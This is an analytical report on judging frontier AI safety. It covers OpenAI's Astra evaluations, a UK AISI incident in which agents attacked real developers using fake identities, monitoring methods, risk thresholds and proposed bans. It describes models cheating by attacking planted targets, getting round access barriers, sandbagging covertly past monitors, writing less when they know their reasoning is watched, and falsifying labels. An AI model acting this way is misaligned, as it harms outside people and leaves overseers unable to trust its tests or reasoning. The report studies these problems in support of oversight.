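OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, it added a second, easier target to the infrastructure surrounding the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the benchmark from the Hugging Face incident. An agent that couldn't solve its assigned problem could cheat by attacking this target without authorisation. In another test, the agent met a barrier such as an access-denied message, and OpenAI recorded whether it looked for a way round. OpenAI also simulated work in Codex, its coding tool, and counted actions that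 a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Falsified data labels in Apollo's task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Seriously misbehaved in simulated coding work | 0.135% of tasks | 0.063% of tasks |

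The zero failure rate is the most impressive figure, and OpenAI used a version of it to launch the model. It should be reported with the number of trials, because 300 trials without a failure would put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and 3,000 would lower that bound to 0.1%. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The company did avoid the most obvious way to inflate the results, which is to train the model for the tests. It wrote the warnings test after training Astra, and it says that it built no training environments aimed at the planted-target test.

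Apollo had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them. It used six environments designed to reveal strategic deception or sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 50.6% of samples. At a lower setting the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Because Astra mentioned being tested so often and the testing period was short, Apollo thought that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment or misalignment.

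80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk, said on its podcast that the testers couldn't tell whether Astra was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway. That goes further than the system card. Apollo was describing how much its own results on deception and sabotage could show, and gave no verdict on the whole model. The British AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tested Astra, reported specific failures and made no claim about how well people could monitor it overall. But the podcast is right on an important point, because OpenAI released Astra even though no outside tester quoted in the card had vouched for its alignment.

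The figure of one half also comes from Apollo's tests, at one setting. OpenAI's coding simulation aroused less suspicion. The company took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra redo that step while another model simulated the software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick out the real conversation from each pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. But Sol is weaker than Astra and may have missed clues that Astra noticed.

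A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. When OpenAI excluded every task in which Astra or Sol had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore can't explain the improvement, though unvoiced suspicion might. OpenAI also looks for "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how someone is grading or monitoring it and acts on that in a way that spoils the result. A second model judges this from the chain of thought, which can show that the suspicion came before the behaviour but not that it caused it.

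To find out whether a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, a tester has to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo and OpenAI tried this in 2025, when they studied the training that had cut scheming to below 1%. Models behaved better when their reasoning showed awareness of a test than when it didn't, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the apparent improvement came from models recognising the tests.

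### Can people rely on the model's written reasoning?

All of these figures include only the suspicions that a model wrote down. Developers have relied on the chain of thought because models have needed to write out their steps, including any incriminating ones, to solve hard problems. This works as long as the model needs to write and can't easily choose what it writes. Astra has less need to write out its steps than earlier models, and it can more easily choose what it writes.

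AISI had models answer mathematics competition problems without writing out any reasoning. Sol had an even chance of solving problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra had the same chance with problems that take 30.9 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When AISI told the models to follow a rule about how they reasoned, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. OpenAI ran similar tests, with instructions such as avoiding certain words. In one, it told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. Models find it harder to control their reasoning as it gets longer, but that is less reassuring when a model can do more without writing any.

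OpenAI then tested whether Astra would use this control to hide something. It ordered Astra to attack the planted target and gave a second model, the monitor, only Astra's chain of thought. The monitor caught every successful attack when OpenAI didn't mention monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra that something was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks came with no written reasoning. OpenAI hadn't asked Astra to hide anything in this version of the test. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

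The most worrying result for a capability red line concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor looking specifically for sandbagging caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

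OpenAI doesn't report that Astra sandbags without being told to. But a regulator would use capability tests to decide whether a model had crossed a red line, and a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. The card places Astra below OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, for example, although the figures OpenAI published three days later for its agents' share of research suggest otherwise. One useful check is to train the model further on the task. If it has been holding back, its score may jump after far less training than learning the skill would take.

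The chain of thought still has some value. OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult mathematics problems in secret while it wrote software, and a monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions detected this every time. A plan that takes pages of reasoning is therefore likely to leave a trace, but a model may quickly decide to answer a question wrongly without leaving one.

This also makes the figures for simulated coding work less reliable. OpenAI identified misbehaviour there by judging the chain of thought, and Astra writes shorter, less revealing reasoning than Sol. OpenAI may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which could explain part of the drop from 0.135% to 0.063%. Some of the improvement is probably real, since Astra also did better on tests that OpenAI scored by the model's actions. But a regulator couldn't assume that the true rate had halved, and even a true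 rate of 0.063% would mean about 630 serious cases in a million tasks.

OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the model's better behaviour outweighed the loss of visibility. The company says it won't accept further losses beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it gives no figure for that limit.

### What a test with real internet access revealed

AISI's *Incident Report* explains how the Claude agent came to invent a second identity to push malicious code onto GitHub. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyberattack challenge 122 times with seven models, mainly to compare two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

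In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, out of the 43 in which AISI used it. Testers can find something that happens in a fifth of runs without 30,000 trials, as long as the test setting allows it to happen. In this test, the agents had an open internet connection, a very hard task and no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents attacked outsiders even in some runs where they had everything they needed.

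The challenge measured the agents' ability, and AISI learned about their behaviour almost by accident. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. A cautious volunteer had already kept the malicious code out of the project. AISI found no resulting harm but admits harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

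AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have decided that the developers it was deceiving were part of the exercise. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic nevertheless described the behaviour as "a severe form of dishonesty".

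A model that thinks it is being tested may therefore behave well because it expects to be graded, or harm real people because it thinks they are characters in the test. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A developer can't excuse a model's misconduct by saying the model thought it was in a test, because a model that often thinks so will sometimes be wrong.

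AISI used the July incident to design a test for Astra. It simulated a difficult cyberattack challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake, with other models imitating the outside world. Astra attacked software projects outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%), sometimes using fake identities and sometimes making honest contributions first to win the developers' trust. When AISI used a sentence in the instructions to state more clearly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Careful users can therefore reduce the risk, but others may not give such clear instructions. Astra asked for permission in 81% of runs, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

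AISI doesn't yet know whether Astra would do this to real targets. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as fake, the 12% is much weaker evidence about real use. Testers can make a simulation more convincing by rewinding the conversation whenever the model expresses suspicion, but the remaining runs may be ones in which the model was suspicious but didn't say so.

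The surest way to make a test realistic is to use the real internet, but then people who never agreed to take part may become targets. AISI now requires a positive reason before it grants internet access and is building monitors that can block an agent during a run. This is the right response to the incident, but it will also make future tests slightly less realistic.

### What other evidence can add

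OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that developers need ways to check alignment beyond the chain of thought. Four such methods are available now, each with a different weakness.

Researchers can record a model's internal activity on examples they know to be tests and examples they know to be real, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe may detect suspicion that the model never writes down. Researchers can also suppress the activity the probe has identified and rerun the test. If the model now behaves worse, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Failure First, a website that has summarised Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, lists a rate of about 29% for unvoiced awareness. This figure is second-hand, but if it's roughly right, counts of written suspicion miss many cases. Probes are limited because researchers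 must train them on known examples, and nobody has recorded a model planning a real takeover.

An auditor can examine the training process, including what the developer rewarded, instead of the finished model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers the training environments, the monitoring of training data, and the danger that a model learns to satisfy the measures of good behaviour without behaving well. Such an audit depends on the quality of its tools. Three days after publishing the document, Anthropic corrected it to say that testers had tried to defeat one key component of the training monitor, not the whole system.

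Even a thorough audit may not explain the result. Astra's control over its own reasoning grew during training, and OpenAI is still looking for the cause. Partly from its records, the company is fairly confident that it didn't reward or penalise the reasoning directly, which would have been the obvious explanation.

**Models that misbehave on purpose.** A clean audit means little unless people know how often the auditors would have found a problem. Researchers can measure this by training a model to have a hidden flaw and giving it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. If the auditors find the flaws in all 20 of 20 models, the rule of three suggests that they would miss at most about one in seven. That rate is far too high for a dangerous model, but at least it's measured. OpenAI's experiments with sabotage and sandbagging took less work, because the company told the model to misbehave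 and so knew what its monitors should have caught. In both methods people choose the flaw, but one that arises by accident in ordinary training may look quite different, and auditors could be much worse at finding it.

A model has least reason to suspect a test when it is doing real work, and a busy company can quickly collect a million records of that work. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The Institute argues that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

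A regulator may have to decide whether to permit use of the model before there are any records of that use. A developer can gather records from low-risk work with few permissions, but they are weak evidence of how the model would behave with access to training code. If the developer widens access step by step, each step is partly an experiment. No clean record, however long, can cover the first day on which the model has a real chance to take control.

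Combining these kinds of evidence helps because, to avoid detection, a model would have to fool a monitor reading its reasoning, hide its internal activity, and leave no sign in the training records that it had learned to do so.

### Evidence that the model did not shape

None of this helps much if the model influenced the evidence. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies three hazard analysis methods from older industries to a typical AI company whose staff use coding agents. It examines people, software, rules and models together, since a system can become dangerous even when every part of it works. One of the eight hazards it identifies is that the system under evaluation influences its own safety criteria, monitoring tools or training data.

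Their main requirement is therefore that the developer must establish and maintain those things independently of the system it is evaluating. If the developer discovers that the system has influenced them, it should set aside the affected evidence until it can get replacement evidence from independent sources. If it has already relied on the affected evidence and losses have followed, it should also identify every assessment that used that evidence, discard the conclusions and evaluate the system again.

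A model can influence a company's tests without intending to. Carlucci and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent writes code, people add it to the company's codebase, and the agent reads that codebase as context for its next task. Over months, more of the company's tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent has a consistent blind spot, the tests will have it too. Human reviewers may not break the cycle, because they usually see the agent's explanation alongside its code and tend to check whether the two match.

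Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and a made-up generic company, so they haven't shown that the cycle is happening anywhere. They also used language models to generate and sort possible failures, and warn that this may have affected which failures they considered. But the conditions for the cycle are in place at Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code.

A strict reading of the requirement would rule out much of the evidence that companies now offer. Anthropic used Claude to check 9.2 million transcripts for incidents like the four it already knew about, and Claude found nothing else as serious. OpenAI used Sol to judge whether its simulations looked real, and another of its models to decide whether Astra was gaming its tests. Using these older models is better than having Astra assess itself, but models from one company share much of their training, so they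 may make the same mistakes.

People couldn't have read 9.2 million transcripts, so a workable rule has to allow some help from AI. The developer could have people check a random sample of the transcripts the AI reviewer cleared. By the rule of three, if they read 300 and found no serious incident, the reviewer could still have missed incidents in up to 1% of all transcripts, or about 92,000. To lower that limit to 100, people would have to read about 276,000 and again find none. Adding a second AI reviewer, built by a different company, would take much less work, but it would help only to the extent that its errors differed from the first reviewer's.

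The problem of independence returns when AI systems write the tests. Suppose Claude writes 30,000 tests for its successor and the successor passes them all. If Claude overlooked a certain kind of deception, none of the tests covers it, and another 30,000 from Claude probably won't either. A developer should report how many tests it ran and how many separate people, organisations and models devised them. People should write some of the tests without AI help and keep them out of any codebase or training data the model could reach. But people write tests slowly, and a test loses much of its value once a model has learned to recognise it. The supply of fresh tests could therefore limit how often a regulator can make a well-informed decision, however quickly companies train new models.

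## How low must the risk be, and could any evidence be enough?

No evidence from a developer can rule out a takeover entirely, so a regulator has to decide how small the chance must be. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and factories have set numerical standards for disaster risk. Those standards measure different things, and each industry can check its estimates in ways that AI companies can't.

### What other regulators accept

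In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2000) recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep an objective of no more than one core-damage accident per reactor every 10,000 years. Such an accident severely damages the reactor's fuel, but it need not kill anyone if the other barriers hold. The Commission has separate goals for deaths, including that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average nearby person's existing risk of sudden accidental death.

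Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance for airliners, each "catastrophic failure condition" should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause one. Such a condition would kill at least two people and usually destroy the aircraft.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets limits on a person's yearly risk of death and on the risk of large accidents. The table lists HSE's figures, from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, beside the American ones.

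| Regulator | What the number measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Core damage, per reactor per year | Objective: 1 in 10,000 |
| FAA | Each catastrophic failure condition, per flight hour | About 1 in 1 billion or less |
| HSE | A worker's risk of death, per year | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE | Risk of death imposed on a member of the public, per year | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 |
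| HSE | Either person's risk of death, per year | Broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| HSE | An accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more, per year | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 |

A company whose risk falls between HSE's upper and lower limits must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, puts "grossly" at a factor of at least ten near the upper limit. A company near that limit can't refuse a measure merely because it costs five times as much as the harm it would prevent.

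These figures are meaningful largely because people can check them. HSE can count deaths at work, and in 1999–2000 about one construction worker in 21,000 died, a rate far below the limit for workers. Core damage is rarer, but 400 reactors that met the American objective would average about one such accident every 25 years, so accident records would eventually reveal a badly mistaken estimate.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often a dangerous combination would occur. In one of the FAA's examples, a part fails once in 10 million hours, and there is a 4 in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed. On a flight of two and a half hours, the chance of both faults is one in a billion. The FAA would still reject this design, because it doesn't allow a hidden fault of this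 kind to have a probability above 1 in 1,000. It also warns that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

### Carrying a number over to AI

Suppose a regulator accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of a takeover that killed all 8 billion people. Multiplying that chance by the number of people gives 800,000 expected deaths. The real outcome would be either no deaths or 8 billion, but the average lets us compare a small chance of a huge disaster with a large chance of a small one. A takeover might also leave many people alive. Christiano thinks it would be reasonably likely to kill many people, and that even if it didn't, it would end human self-determination (Christiano and Wiblin). A count of deaths leaves out that loss.

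Two HSE limits imply very different maximum risks of extinction. If the chance of everyone dying were 1 in 10,000 each year, each person's risk would be exactly at HSE's limit for the public. HSE's limit for large accidents is a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of killing 50 people, which works out at 0.01 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths that low among 8 billion people, the yearly chance of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 800 billion. HSE intends the accident limit only for major industrial sites, and nobody could show that any technology met the extrapolated figure, so a regulator that applied it would in effect prohibit the technology. But a regulator that considered only individual risk would be treating the death of everyone as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

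Current estimates of takeover risk are far above even the more lenient limit of 1 in 10,000. Christiano estimates the risk at about 50% if AI is built in the fastest and easiest way, which is about 5,000 times that limit. He also thinks there is a high risk of a takeover within three years. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. These figures are not a consensus, because other experts think AI will never have the combination of abilities needed for a takeover.

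But the gap would remain even if Christiano's number were much too high. Suppose he is too pessimistic by a factor of 100 and the remaining 0.5% risk is spread over 50 years. The yearly risk would then be 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public. So anyone who claims that AI development is comfortably within other industries' limits has to argue that his number is too high by much more than a factor of 100. A company might reply that its own model adds only part of the total risk, since rivals would build something similar anyway, but the public would still face all of it.

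### Could anyone calculate the risk of a takeover?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, discusses how AI companies could use risk thresholds like those in other industries. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept. Companies have mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. A company could use a risk threshold directly, by comparing a model's estimated risk with the limit, or indirectly, to decide where to set its capability thresholds. Koessler and her co-authors favour the indirect use for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

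Under the indirect method, a regulator might decide that a model used for internal research may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking control. It then estimates that a model able to do most AI research unaided has a 10% chance of getting a real opportunity to take control, a 1% chance of acting on that opportunity, and a 10% chance of succeeding if it does. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10,000. The regulator would set the capability threshold at about that model's level and require stronger safeguards for anything more capable.

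But if each of the three estimates is too low by a factor of three, the true risk is 27 times the limit. Even for ordinary industrial accidents, HSE warns its inspectors that estimates of frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. For a takeover, as Christiano points out, there are no similar past events from which to calculate a rate, so any estimate of the risk is an opinion.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which the physicist Max Tegmark co-wrote, proposes one way to measure the risk instead of relying on opinion. In scalable oversight, weaker AI systems that people trust supervise stronger ones. The paper presents a mathematical framework for estimating how often the supervisor would succeed as the gap in ability grows. Tegmark and his co-authors argue that if researchers tested the framework in realistic settings, the supervisor's chance of failure would be an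 estimate of the probability that a powerful AI system escapes control.

They call this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 because he and his colleagues had estimated the chance of igniting the atmosphere at below 3 in 100,000. With 8 billion people at stake, a risk of that size would mean up to 240,000 expected deaths. The physicists could at least base their calculation on what they knew about nuclear reactions. Nobody has an equivalent theory of what a model more capable than people would do, and the supervisors' success in one setting may be weak evidence of success in another.

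Setting a single probability for each model would also be incomplete, because people would take the risk repeatedly. As Tegmark and his co-authors point out, the chance that people are still in control shrinks exponentially with the number of times they take the risk. Suppose five companies each train four frontier models a year and a regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk from each model. The total risk is about 1 in 500 a year, or 2% over a decade. To keep the total for a century below 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to limit each model's risk to about 1 in 20 million. Regulators therefore have to limit the total risk over a period as well as the risk from each model, and make the limit for each model stricter as companies train models more often.

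The best argument for using thresholds, even without a reliable method for estimating risk, is that people can challenge an explicit estimate. If a developer claims a 1% chance that its agents would seize an opportunity, a critic can ask how that fits with the attack on Hugging Face, which roughly 700 out of 1,200 agents joined. A claim that the risk is "acceptably low" gives the critic much less to argue with. A regulator that doesn't set a numerical threshold still accepts some level of risk whenever it approves a model, but nobody can tell whether it accepts the same level each time.

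A numerical risk estimate can look more reliable than it is. Travers reports that when American officials considered revising their nuclear safety goals, a representative of the consumer group Public Citizen feared that they would use the revision to relax regulation, and doubted that the industry's risk models were valid. He names three kinds of uncertainty that officials should consider: the figures in a risk model may be wrong, the model may misrepresent how accidents happen, or it may omit some kinds of accident. Omission is the most serious of these for an AI takeover, since a system more capable than people might find a route that nobody had listed.

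The FAA exempts cabin equipment for emergency evacuations from its probability rules because too many factors affect an evacuation for anyone to determine the probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An AI regulator could similarly use risk estimates only to refuse permission. It would stop a project if the developer's own estimate were above the limit, but a developer with a lower estimate would still need working safeguards and evidence free of the model's influence. Developers would have a strong incentive to underestimate the risk, but an underestimate would do less damage because it couldn't secure permission by itself.

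### When is waiting worth its cost?

Refusing permission also does harm if the model would have been safe. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI led to medical advances that prevented 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would result in about 600,000 more deaths. That is close to the 800,000 expected deaths from a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, so at that level of risk a year's delay would barely be worthwhile even if it eliminated the danger.

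At higher levels of risk, the comparison strongly favours delay, provided the delay reduces the risk. Even if AI could have prevented all 60 million deaths during a year's delay, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.2%. A delay that leaves the risk at 10% saves nobody, so the case for delay depends less on the size of the risk than on what people could learn or fix in the meantime.

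Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing 100 units of benefit a year for ten years, and a 10% chance of being dangerous and causing an irreversible loss of 5,000 units. Deploying it now is worth 400 units on average (900 minus 500). Waiting a year gives up a tenth of the benefit but may reveal the danger before deployment.

| How often a year's wait would reveal a dangerous system | Average value of waiting | Average value of deploying now |
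|---|---|---|
| Never | 310 | 400 |
| Half the time | 560 | 400 |
| Always | 810 | 400 |

Waiting a year is the better choice here if it would expose at least 18% of dangerous systems. But if people would notice the danger within a year of deployment and could withdraw the system after losing only 50 units, deploying now would be worth 895, more than even the most informative wait. Using the system would then be the quickest way to learn about it, and the potential loss would be small enough to justify the risk.

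*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a general version of this problem. In its model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. People learn "by doing", when a company scales the technology up, and "by waiting", as time passes. Scaling up can't be reversed, so learning by doing may lock in a harmful technology, while learning by waiting postpones any benefits. The company may know more than the regulator. It also wants to take more risk than society would, because it doesn't bear all the harm or captures an unusually large share of the gains.

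Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's best policy is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may scale the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as it learns more. Below the cap, the company is free to choose its own level, with no taxes or rewards. The proof that this policy gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows, relies on the company's appetite for risk. If even a company that enjoys risk chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying or sees value in keeping its options open, and society also benefits from its caution.

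They also prove that the regulator would sometimes want to abandon any other policy with the same guarantee. A company that expected this might push ahead, hoping the regulator would back down once the technology had advanced. In a further version of the model, people can also use the time to make a harmful technology safe, which gets harder at larger scales, so waiting early is worth more than waiting late.

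Unlike Amodei's proposed waiting period, a speed limit of this kind restricts the size of each step. But the regulator would need a reliable measure of how far the technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo also model a single company that can't evade the limit, and they leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

They don't campaign for a pause, and in June 2026 they judged that the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. The attack on Hugging Face a month later supports their point about learning by doing, since researchers learned things from it about groups of agents that they might never have discovered by waiting. But they could learn from the attack because the damage was limited. A developer can't use the same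 argument for a step that might end in a takeover, because nobody would then be in a position to apply the lessons.

### Should passing the tests be enough?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories call for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. They would lift the ban only once there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. A developer therefore couldn't proceed just because its own tests, or one regulator's experts, found the system safe, and even unanimous agreement among scientists wouldn't be enough without public support.

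Asking the public has a precedent. HSE allows workers to face ten times as much risk as members of the public who have a danger imposed on them. Its limit for large accidents came from both a calculation and a political decision. Parliament discussed the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers judged it just tolerable once improvements had been made. Technical experts can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether everyone else should bear it.

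The condition about scientific consensus is harder to defend. Researchers disagree about basic questions such as whether an intelligence explosion is likely, and the statement doesn't specify what share of them would have to agree, so a determined minority could block development indefinitely. Scientists may also be unable to agree that a method controls superintelligence until someone has tried it on one, which the ban forbids. Supporters can answer that the ban leaves weaker systems available for research, and that scientists often agree about things they haven't tried when they have a well-tested theory. No such theory exists for controlling AI, so the condition would probably keep the ban in place for a long time, an outcome many of the signatories would be content with.

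Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, the bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. No safety finding would make such a system legal. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

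For other advanced AI, the bill would instead pause development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The department would monitor models throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

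The pause therefore ends once rules and a review process exist, and doesn't require evidence about any particular model. A government that wanted to resume quickly could write weak rules, while one that opposed AI could delay its rules for years. The permanent ban would also require officials to decide when a model had passed human ability "across most domains", and a model that can deliberately do badly on tests could be wrongly judged to fall below that threshold. Officials would have a similar problem confirming that a dangerous ability was really gone.

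The strongest argument for a ban despite these difficulties comes from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project. Common Dreams reports their view that regulating models case by case is doomed to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict a model's dangers. If so, a licence would officially approve dangerous development and might be worse than no licence at all. Their argument also counts against a ban based on tests of ability, but a ban could use a cruder limit, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use for training. Such a cap would block some harmless models, but that is a smaller mistake than approving a dangerous one if the danger is as great as they believe.

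Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause or ban: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The benefits count against delay, but they don't outweigh a risk of several per cent unless waiting would do little to reduce it. The third reason matters most, but a belief that safety is possible doesn't show that a particular company has achieved it, and he hasn't specified what evidence would change his mind. His proposed law would still constrain companies considerably, since it would let the authorities block a model.

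President Trump has resisted even milder oversight than Amodei wants. The case for his position rests largely on competition. The Los Angeles Times notes that one of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions is that China might continue while the United States slowed down. Another reasonable objection, a domestic one, is that the bill would hold up a broad class of advanced systems, including harmless ones, while officials set up a department. Sanders thinks that Trump is mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown and understands very little about the danger. On China, Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, several employees of leading AI companies supported it, but it seemed unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled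 Congress.

### The case that no present evidence could be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that nobody can now produce evidence good enough to justify continuing development. They divide AI development into the time before a system is powerful enough to kill everyone and the time after. Before that point, scientists can learn as they usually do, by making mistakes and correcting them. But a method of control that worked on weaker systems would have to work on the first system past that point, since nobody would survive a failure to try again. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that today's scientific community relies too heavily on trial and error for a problem of this kind.

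On this view, a longer record of good behaviour or a larger set of tests wouldn't help, because all of that evidence comes from before the model has a real opportunity to cause harm. Yudkowsky and Soares want something closer to the kind of knowledge that lets an engineer calculate how much load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. Their argument is stronger than it might have seemed a few years ago, because it is hard to test a model that is waiting for a real opportunity.

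Even so, Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a permanent ban. They think it would eventually fail, because researchers would find more efficient ways to build AI or someone would evade the rules. They also think that keeping humanity at its present level of ability forever would be a poor choice. They would use a temporary ban, perhaps lasting several decades, to develop biotechnology that makes people much more intelligent. The enhanced researchers might then understand the problem well enough to solve it on the first attempt. In their view, permission to continue would therefore depend on a change in the people doing the research, not on a test result from a particular model.

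Their plan has serious weaknesses. If it relied on genetic engineering before birth, the first enhanced children would need at least 20 years to grow up and become researchers, and nobody knows whether they would be capable enough. In the meantime, enforcement would get harder. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, the computing power needed to build a given model would fall about 59,000-fold in a decade. A ban would slow this because far fewer people would work on it, but even if efficiency doubled only every two years, the computing power needed would fall 32-fold in a decade. Governments that began by inspecting a few large data centres might eventually have to monitor many small ones.

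Critics can also question the sharp division between before and after. If AI systems become more capable in small steps, each system gives people some evidence about the next, and a failure may be serious without being final. Christiano considers the danger very high, yet he describes the available fixes as promising but partial. He wants to slow down until security, governance and risk management are good enough for people to stop later if they need to. That position depends on the steps staying small. If a company's models improved tenfold between safety reviews, evidence from the last model would be little help in judging the new one, and Yudkowsky and Soares's description of the problem would be close to correct.

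## What was required before earlier pauses were lifted?

OpenAI paused training of its best models twice in 2026. Each time, it set its own conditions for resuming and judged for itself when it had met them. Governments have taken far longer to make similar decisions. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner after two crashes, and the White House stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Both later lifted their pauses, on very different grounds.

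| What stopped | Trigger | Conditions for resuming | Who set and checked them | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack; signs of Critical cyberattack ability in Astra | Stronger isolation, monitoring and evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | An agent reached the internet | Proof that the gap was closed; more attempts to break the defences | OpenAI | 11 days |
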